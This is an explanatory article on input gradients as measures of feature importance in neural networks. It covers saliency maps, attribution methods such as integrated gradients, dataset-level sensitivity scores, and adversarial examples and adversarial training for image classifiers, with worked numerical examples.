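# Input gradients as a measure of feature importance, and the dispute over non-robust features

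## Background: models, features, gradients and small perturbations

An input gradient is the list of derivatives of a model's output with respect to each number in its input. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes and the others stay fixed. Researchers who want to know why a neural network labelled a photograph "dog" often compute this list, treat the pixels with large entries as important, and draw the result as a picture called a saliency map. Researchers also use nearly the same list to find a tiny change to the photograph that makes the network mislabel it.

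Since 2019 that second use has contributed to a dispute over non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict the correct label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Some researchers hold that image classifiers owe much of their accuracy to such patterns, and others doubt it. Both the saliency maps and the dispute depend on how far the things that change a model's output are also the things it uses to predict correctly. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, so the examples below do too.

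### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function from many numbers to a few. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual set-up. A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a list $x$ of $hw$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour image needs three times as many. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers each. The network passes this list through a series of layers and produces one raw score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_m$, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, which users treat as probabilities:

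$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, so a change to the image can raise a class's logit without raising that class's probability. Anyone who reports an input gradient therefore has to say which output they differentiated.

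A loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Standard training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to minimize the average loss on unmodified training images.

### The gradient and the backward pass

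The partial derivative of a function $f$ with respect to input number $x_i$ is the change in $f$ per unit change in $x_i$, in the limit of a very small change:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is the list with a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient $\nabla_x f$ is the list of all these derivatives at one input. Estimating it by slightly changing each input number in turn would take more than three thousand runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image.

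A single backward pass computes the derivative of the output with respect to every input. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function $y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. A forward pass first computes and stores the terms $\ln 2 = 0.693$, $x_1 x_2 = 10$ and $\sin 5 = -0.959$, which give $y = 11.652$. The backward pass then starts from the output and applies the chain rule to each term. The derivative of $y$ is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine. Since $x_1$ enters through the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and the product, with slope 5, its derivative is 5.5. Since $x_2$ enters through the product, with slope 2, and the sine, with slope $\cos 5 = 0.284$, its derivative is $2 - 0.284 = 1.716$. The same procedure works for a neural network, which is a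 much longer chain of equally simple steps.

According to Baydin and colleagues, finding a gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much, however many inputs there are. In their timings of a function with 50 inputs, the reverse method took about twice as long as the function itself, while nudging took almost 29 times as long. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical figure of four to five times, and adds that the method can use a lot of memory because the computer must keep the stored pieces until the sweep reaches them.

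Backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, is this procedure applied to the loss. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the parameters and holds the images fixed. The same sweep can also deliver the derivatives with respect to the image, with the parameters fixed, and those are the ones that matter here. For the cross-entropy they are a mixture of the logits' own input gradients:

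$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

A step along $\nabla_x L$ lowers the correct class's logit relative to a weighted average of all the logits. This is why someone explaining a prediction and someone attacking it select similar input features.

### Pixels are not the only features

The gradient has one entry per input coordinate, which for an image is one colour value of one pixel. People usually want to know about something larger than a pixel, such as whether the network used the animal's ears or the grass in the background. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define a feature as any function from the input to a number in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). This definition covers both a single pixel and a score for how furry the animal looks. In their simplified account, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and takes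 the sign of the total. The last layer of a real network does something close to this.

Their definition includes functions that no person could name or see, and the dispute is about features of that kind. Other researchers use "feature" for something inside the network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a concept that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. The two senses are compatible, because the strength of the activation along a direction is also a number that depends on the input.

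The input gradient has an entry for each pixel, but none for a feature that spreads over many pixels, such as furriness. If $g(x)$ measures furriness, a small change $\delta$ to the image changes $g$ by about $\nabla_x g \cdot \delta$, the sum of each pixel's change times that pixel's effect on furriness. The same $\delta$ will usually change many other features too, so the pixel derivatives alone do not show which feature's change affected the output.

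### The linear model

In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per input number and a constant $b$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every input, so the gradient is the list of weights and describes the model completely, apart from the constant.

Even so, the gradient does not settle which input mattered most in a given case. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An extra dollar in the second investment yields almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.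 The second investment therefore ranks higher by weight and the first by contribution. Both rankings are correct, because the weights measure how much an extra dollar would add, while the contributions measure how much of the final capital came from each investment.

A contribution also depends on a reference value. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) defines the contribution as $w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$, the weight times the difference between the input and its reference value $\tilde{x}_i$. The investment example implicitly sets the reference to zero, which is natural for money but less so for pixels, where zero means black. A method that divides the output among the inputs in this way is an attribution method. Attribution differs in kind from sensitivity, as the units show. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural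 networks in geoscience, points out that sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while attribution has units of output.

Papers use the terms "local" and "global" inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the weights a "local" attribution, because a derivative describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and the products of weight and input a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the labels, calling the weights global because they hold for every input and the products local because they belong to one.

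When the function is nonlinear, the gradient also varies from input to input. The geoscience study uses the example $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine term, but the derivative is zero with respect to $x_2$ and one with respect to $x_1$.

### Small changes that flip the label

To say that a change to an image is small, one needs a measure of size. Two are standard:

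$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any coordinate, so a limit on it lets every pixel change by up to that amount at once. The limit on either norm is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets used by RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10 they are 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Screens store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the full eight steps, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 1.7, well over the 0.5 budget.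 A claim that a feature is robust or non-robust is always relative to a norm and an $\varepsilon$, and Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ for which

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \neq y$$

where $C(x')$ is the model's label for $x'$ and $y$ is the label that a person would give to both $x$ and $x'$. Attacks on linear spam filters go back to 2004, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network.

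Random noise is much less effective at causing errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of the team's small networks misclassified every image after adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel. Random noise more than four times as large caused the same network to misclassify only 4.3% of images. Many of the adversarial perturbations also transferred, meaning that they worked against networks the team had trained separately, including some trained on entirely different images. Any account of adversarial examples has to explain this transfer.

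A plain linear classifier in the same experiments failed at about the same size of change, 0.062. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If $\eta$ is the change to the input, the score becomes $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. This shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 coordinates, weights of size 0.1 and a limit of 8/255, the shift is 9.6, enough to lower a probability from 99% to below 1% in a two-class model. If each coordinate moved in a random direction instead, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would shift by around 0.17. On the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, the most damaging change with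 $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the loss gradient and took a single step, $\eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. They took its success as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around ordinary inputs. That part of the argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks whose functions are made up of many linear pieces, and found that a path in the gradient-sign direction crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The number of pieces doesn't show how sharply the slope changes between them, so the network might still be roughly linear along the path. But the finding is a good reason not to trust one gradient for the whole step.

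### Repeated steps, and training against them

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y) \right)$$

Projected gradient descent, despite its name, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings the result back within the allowed perturbation size, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm means clipping any coordinate that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. The method repeats these two operations. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, use 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ and restart the search five times.

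PGD can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters by running the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

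They also gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which in practice means running PGD on each batch of training images. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists, from 2024, classifies 75.28% correctly under a standard set of four attacks at 8/255, and 93.6% of unmodified images.

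Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. Where Bunzel could compare a listed model with a normally trained one of the same architecture, the robust model's accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

All of these methods suit images because a pixel value can increase or decrease by a tiny amount. Text is harder, as NIST notes, because words are discrete and a changed sentence still has to keep its meaning. This is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions from image classifiers to language models.

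### Sensitivity and reliance

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because models are sensitive to features that predict the label, and that the models have learned to rely on those features. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and reliance is how much the model's correct predictions on ordinary inputs depend on that feature. A successful attack shows that the model is sensitive to something, since attacks are designed to find whatever changes the output most, but it doesn't directly show that the model relies on it.

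Even a linear model can be sensitive to a feature without relying on it. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are blank in every training image. Standard training changes a weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, which is always zero for these pixels, so their weights keep their random starting values. The input gradient includes those weights at full size, and an attacker can exploit them. Yet setting them all to zero would not change the model's answer on any training image. Anyone can see from the data that a corner pixel carries no information, but looking at the data won't show whether a faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels, invisible to people, predicts the label. This leaves open the question of when sensitivity to a feature shows that the model relies on it.

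## How a derivative measures sensitivity

A derivative describes an infinitely small change, while people who want to explain a prediction usually care about changes of some real size. The first-order approximation connects the two. Suppose that a change $\delta$ moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$ along a straight line. At the start of the line, each input number moves the output at a rate equal to its derivative times its own change, and these effects add up. If the rates stayed constant along the whole line, the total change in the output would be their sum. For small changes they nearly do:

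$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta = f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, \delta_i$$

When only one input changes, only its term remains, so a large derivative means that a small change to that input moves the output a lot.

The approximation fails when the slope changes over the step. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$, where the derivatives are 3 and 2. If both inputs rise by 0.01, the approximation predicts a change of 0.05 and the true change is 0.0501. If both rise by 1, it predicts 5 and the true change is 6. The difference is the product of the two changes, an interaction that single-input derivatives cannot capture. For a smooth function, the error grows roughly with the square of the step size. For a network made of linear pieces, the approximation is exact until the step crosses into another piece, and after that it can be wrong by any amount.

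Decision trees are an extreme case. Their output is constant over whole regions and jumps at the borders, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, however much the tree uses the input. Partly for this reason, *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) recommends replacing derivatives with the difference $f(x + h) - f(x)$ for a chosen step $h$. In one of the paper's examples, reading the slope as the effect of a one-unit increase gives an error almost as large as the effect itself. However, the user has to choose the step, and a long step can leave the range of the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. For images, computing the differences is also far slower than a backward pass, so derivatives remain the usual choice there.

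### From pruning inputs to explaining predictions

Engineers used input derivatives on neural networks long before saliency maps, mostly to find inputs they could drop. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, gives the derivative for a network with one hidden layer as the slope of the output unit times a sum over hidden units, where each term is the product of the output weight, the hidden unit's slope and the input weight. The slopes depend on the input, so each example has its own set of derivatives.

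Zurada's group tried the method on a network with four random inputs and two outputs, neither of which depended on the fourth input. After training, the derivatives for that input were low for both outputs. The group removed it, retrained, and reached the same accuracy. When they removed an input that the task needed, the squared error stayed at about 0.25 per example instead of falling to 0.001. In this test, sensitivity was a good guide to how much the network relied on an input. In a harder test with 20 inputs and noisy data, the ranking separated the strong inputs from the rest, but it placed two inputs that weakly affected the outputs below some that had no relation to the outputs.

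*Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994) describes a similar measure by Dennis Ruck, which summed absolute derivatives over many points and was already called "saliency". Two other researchers averaged absolute derivatives over data from a nuclear power plant to learn which measurements most affected its heat rate. In nearly all of this work, the goal was one score per input for the whole dataset.

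In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained each prediction using the gradient of the predicted probability at that input, which they called an explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. For a handwritten 2, the vector marked where to add strokes to turn it into an 8. The vector describes the model's behaviour whether or not the prediction is correct.

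Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. They began with a linear score, where they took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance, and then used the first-order approximation to treat the network as linear near one image. The derivatives take the place of the weights. To make a saliency map, they proceeded as follows:

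1. Run the image through the network and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Run one backward pass from that class's logit to the pixels, which gives three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three at each pixel, and draw the resulting grid as a picture.

For the maps they published, they did this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image and averaged the results.

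Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object. The approximation supports the description but not the expectation, which is a guess about images and networks. They had some evidence for the guess. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation program to fill in the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this method failed on 46.4% of test images, even with five guesses at the class. The winner failed on 29.9% and the group's own entry from the year before failed on 50.0%, but both had trained on marked object locations.

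So the maps carried information about where objects were, although the network had seen only labels. The result is weaker evidence of which features the network relied on. The segmentation program helped locate the objects, and a map that highlighted the dog would score well in the contest even if the network had recognised the dog by the grass. Other researchers later tested this more directly.

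### Choices that change the answer

Two people can compute gradients for the same network and image but rank the pixels differently if they choose different outputs, units, or ways of handling signs.

The logit and the probability of a class have different gradients:

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla_x z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k \Big)$$

A pixel that raises every logit equally is bright on a logit map and dark on a probability map. The gradient of the loss for the same label is $-\nabla_x p_c / p_c$, so its map matches the probability map except for its sign and overall brightness.

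Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities when they generated artificial images to represent a class, because an image can reach a high probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried probabilities and found the images less clear. Probabilities also make gradients harder to compare between images. With two classes, converting a logit derivative into a probability derivative means multiplying it by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. For the same logit derivatives, the probability gradient is therefore about 250 times smaller at 99.9% than at 50%, an instance of a wider problem called saturation.

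The sign of a derivative matters because a pixel can count for a class or against it. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014) point out in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* that in a map of squared derivatives for a digit, edges that should be present look the same as those that should be absent. The sign is especially useful when an input has a plain meaning. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) used the sign in a text classifier to tell words that favour a topic from words that count against it.

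Squaring also exaggerates differences. If two inputs have derivatives of 3 and 1, their shares of the total are 75% and 25% by absolute value but 90% and 10% by square. The ranking of pixels also depends on how the map combines each pixel's three colour derivatives. A pixel with derivatives 0.3, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 if the map keeps the maximum, but below it if the map adds the three.

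Changing a feature's units can scale its derivative by any factor, which can change how the features rank. Suppose a lending model's predicted probability of repayment rises by 0.00002 per dollar of income and by 0.005 per year of age. Age then looks 250 times as important as income. Measuring income in thousands of dollars raises its derivative to 0.02, four times that of age, without changing the model.

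To compare derivatives for inputs on different scales, Zurada multiplied each derivative by the observed range of its input. Scholbeck and colleagues mention using a step of one standard deviation instead. Both methods make the scores depend on the data as well as the model. A single millionaire in the dataset, for example, would widen the range of income and so raise its score under Zurada's method. Pixels mostly don't need such adjustments because they share one scale. Recording them from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every derivative 255 times smaller but doesn't change their ranking. If a program rescales each colour by a different constant, though, the colour with the largest derivative at a pixel can change.

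### Averages over a dataset

To get one score per input for the whole model, researchers usually average the squared derivative over the data:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

Koyamada and colleagues call the list of these scores the standard sensitivity map. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, take the square root and rescale the scores to add up to 100. They checked the method on artificial data from a known formula,

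$$y = \cos x_1 + \sin x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + \tfrac{1}{100} x_5 + \text{noise}$$

with every input drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the formula itself, the root-mean-square derivatives are about 0.66, 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.01. The trained network's scores fitted this well: $x_3$ scored twice as high as $x_4$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were close together, and $x_5$ was negligible.

On real data about credit card defaults, the same group kept the inputs that made up 90% of the total score, about 10 of 23, and trained a smaller network on them. Its test error was 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the original network, so the other inputs were unnecessary for predicting defaults. The original network may still have relied on them, though, because several inputs described the same payment history, and a retrained network can learn to get the same information from the inputs that remain.

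Other fields use similar scores. Statisticians use the average marginal effect, which averages either the signed derivative or the change in output for a fixed step. Engineers who study simulations use elementary effects, which Max Morris introduced in 1991. An elementary effect is the change in output divided by a step that need not be small, so it generalises the derivative. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures are averages of derivatives over random or evenly scattered points in the input space, whereas the score above uses points from the data.

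When derivatives are averaged with their signs, positive and negative effects can cancel. In the formula above, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $-\sin x_1$, which averages to zero, so the average marginal effect of $x_1$ is zero even though $x_1$ changes the output. The same can happen with real data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to tell an iris species with mid-sized petals from two others, one with smaller petals and one with larger. Larger petals make a small-petalled flower look more like the mid-sized species and a large-petalled flower look less like it.

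The choice of points matters because a classifier's output changes mostly near the border between classes. Steppe illustrates this with two classes that do not overlap. The slope is steepest in the gap between them, where there are no data, so the average slope is smaller over the data than over the whole input space. The relative scores hardly changed, with a useful input scoring about nine times as high as pure noise whichever points Steppe used. But that network had a single hidden unit, so its gradient varied in length but always lay along the same line. In a larger network, the gradient's direction can vary too, so the relative scores may depend on which points are used.

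An average can also understate an input that matters a lot for a few examples. Suppose the derivative for input A is 4 on 1% of the examples and 0 on the rest, while the derivative for input B is always 0.5. The average is then 0.04 for A and 0.5 for B, although A has the larger derivative on that 1% of examples.

| Summary over the data | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 0.04 | 0.5 |
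| Root mean square | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.5 |

B wins on both averages, and A wins by a factor of eight on the maximum. Zurada proposed the maximum for exactly this case, with the warning that a few odd examples can then make a useless input look important. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by plotting a whole family of averages,

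$$M_\alpha = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_n) \right|^\alpha \right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This measure equals the mean absolute derivative at $\alpha = 1$ and the root mean square at $\alpha = 2$, and it approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ grows. The curve for B is flat, while the curve for A starts lower and rises above it at about $\alpha = 2.2$. A steep climb suggests that an input matters only in part of the data, though the curve doesn't show which part.

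Baehrens and colleagues give a chemical example of what such an average can miss. They trained a model on counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict which of 6,512 compounds cause mutations. When they ranked the substructures by average derivative over the test compounds, nine of ten known toxic ones came near the top. One of them, the epoxide group, had positive derivatives in almost all the non-steroids that contained it, but derivatives just below zero in the steroids that did. The average alone would have suggested a positive derivative for steroids too. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, and the model had learned this exception from the data.

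### Changing many inputs at once

All the scores so far change one input at a time. Koyamada and colleagues extended the squared score to joint changes. If $v$ is a list of changes with total length 1, the mean squared derivative in that direction is

$$s(v) = v^\top K v, \qquad K_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right]$$

The diagonal of $K$ holds the single-input scores, and the other entries show whether two inputs tend to push the output in the same direction. If two inputs both have a derivative of 1 everywhere, each scores 1 alone. Raising them together scores 2, while raising one and lowering the other scores 0, a difference that can't be seen from the single-input scores.

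This method finds one direction for a whole dataset. An attacker can choose a new direction for each image, and usually works under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Because that budget limits each input separately, the largest first-order change moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign, as in the linear model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \nabla f \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right| = \varepsilon \, \|\nabla f\|_1$$

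The sum of absolute values, or $\ell_1$ norm, is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. If the input can move a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the largest change in $f$ is, to first order, $\varepsilon \|\nabla f\|_2$, and moving along the gradient produces it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 input numbers. Suppose that each has a derivative of 0.001 in absolute value, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255, a single step of colour. Changing one number moves the output by about 0.000004. Changing all of them in the helpful direction moves it by

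$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59$$

If each number moves by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the effects cancel. The typical total is proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388 here, and comes to 0.0015. The aligned change produces a total 388 times as large, although no number moves further than in the random case.

The effect depends on the gradient being spread out. If one input had a derivative of 0.388 and the rest had derivatives of zero, the gradient would have the same $\ell_2$ length, but the largest change under the $\ell_\infty$ budget would be only 0.0015. A saliency map is a poor measure of this total change because programs usually scale each map to its own brightest pixel. Two networks can therefore produce identical maps even if one has derivatives a hundred times larger.

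### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this calculation. For a linear model, it gives their shift of $\varepsilon m n$, and they argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same result to apply. Designers choose nearly linear components because these are easy to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues see the vulnerability as a side effect of that choice.

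Their experiments fit the calculation. On one ImageNet photograph, changing each input by one colour step, the same budget as in the example above, was enough to alter the label. When they moved a digit along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the logits, the curves were visibly made up of straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Training on noisy images helped little, which fits the cancellation of random changes. A network trained with a random change of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

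The linear view may also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a change that aligns with one network's gradient should align with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When the deep network and the linear model both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The team acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all of the mistakes that transferred.

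The RBF network also gives some support to the idea that linearity makes networks vulnerable to attack. Attacks made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. The comparison is imperfect because RBF networks generalise poorly. When the team tried to train more capable models that were nonlinear enough to resist attack, the models could not fit even the training data well.

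The number of inputs alone cannot explain the vulnerability, however. If an image's resolution is doubled by replacing each pixel with four copies, and a linear model gives each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight, the number of inputs quadruples. But the sum of absolute weights stays the same, and so does the largest shift an attacker can cause. More inputs allow a larger shift only if the weights shrink more slowly than the number of inputs grows. To change the prediction, the shift must also exceed the model's margin. A change of 0.59 is large for a probability, but it would not overturn a lead of 5 between two logits. For a deep network, the sum is only a first-order estimate of the shift.

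Training could produce networks whose derivatives add up to so much in at least two ways. Many faint patterns may each help to predict the label, in which case training would give them weight. Training may also leave useless weights in place, as it does on the blank corner pixels of MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defeated a linear classifier for 3s and 7s with a pattern made from the signs of its own weights, and the pattern did not look to them related to either digit. Useful and useless weights add to the sum of absolute derivatives in the same way, so we cannot tell from its size how much each kind contributes.

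## Where the derivative misstates importance

The size of a derivative can misstate the input's importance even when a model has only one input. The derivative can be near zero where the function has just flattened after a large rise, or large where the function is steep but its output varies little overall.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan illustrate the flat case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with the function

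$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

If a function's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1, its slope at $x = 2$ is 0. A saliency map would assign $x$ no importance there, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The function has saturated, as a classifier's probabilities do when it is confident.

One early remedy was gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. For a linear model, this is the weight times the input value. It doesn't help here, because the input is 2 and the derivative is 0, so the product is still 0.

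Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients instead. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages each derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

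In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1. For a real network, a program estimates the integral from gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line.

The result equals the full change in the output, and this is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies an axiom called completeness:

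$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over the possible orders, which gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They argued that further axioms single out their method, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves four corrected versions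 of that claim, each from a different set of axioms.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* considers every attribution method that is complete and linear (the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions) and that assigns zero to inputs that have no effect. For a smooth function, each of these methods equals the gradient times $(x - x')$ plus a remainder. If the method also responds gradually to changes in the function, the function's curvature limits the size of the remainder. These methods therefore agree closely with gradient × input on a nearly linear model, and differ from it only where the function curves. In the saturation example, the gradient term is zero, so the remainder is the entire attribution.

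### Choosing a baseline

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, a map that multiplies by the input will never highlight the ball.

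Gradient × input has an implicit baseline too, the image whose pixel values are all zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify MNIST digits identically, one reading pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A white pixel with a derivative of 3 gets a score of 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. The two networks have the same raw gradients, but their gradient × input maps differ, as do their integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Their integrated gradients match when both networks use the black image as the baseline.

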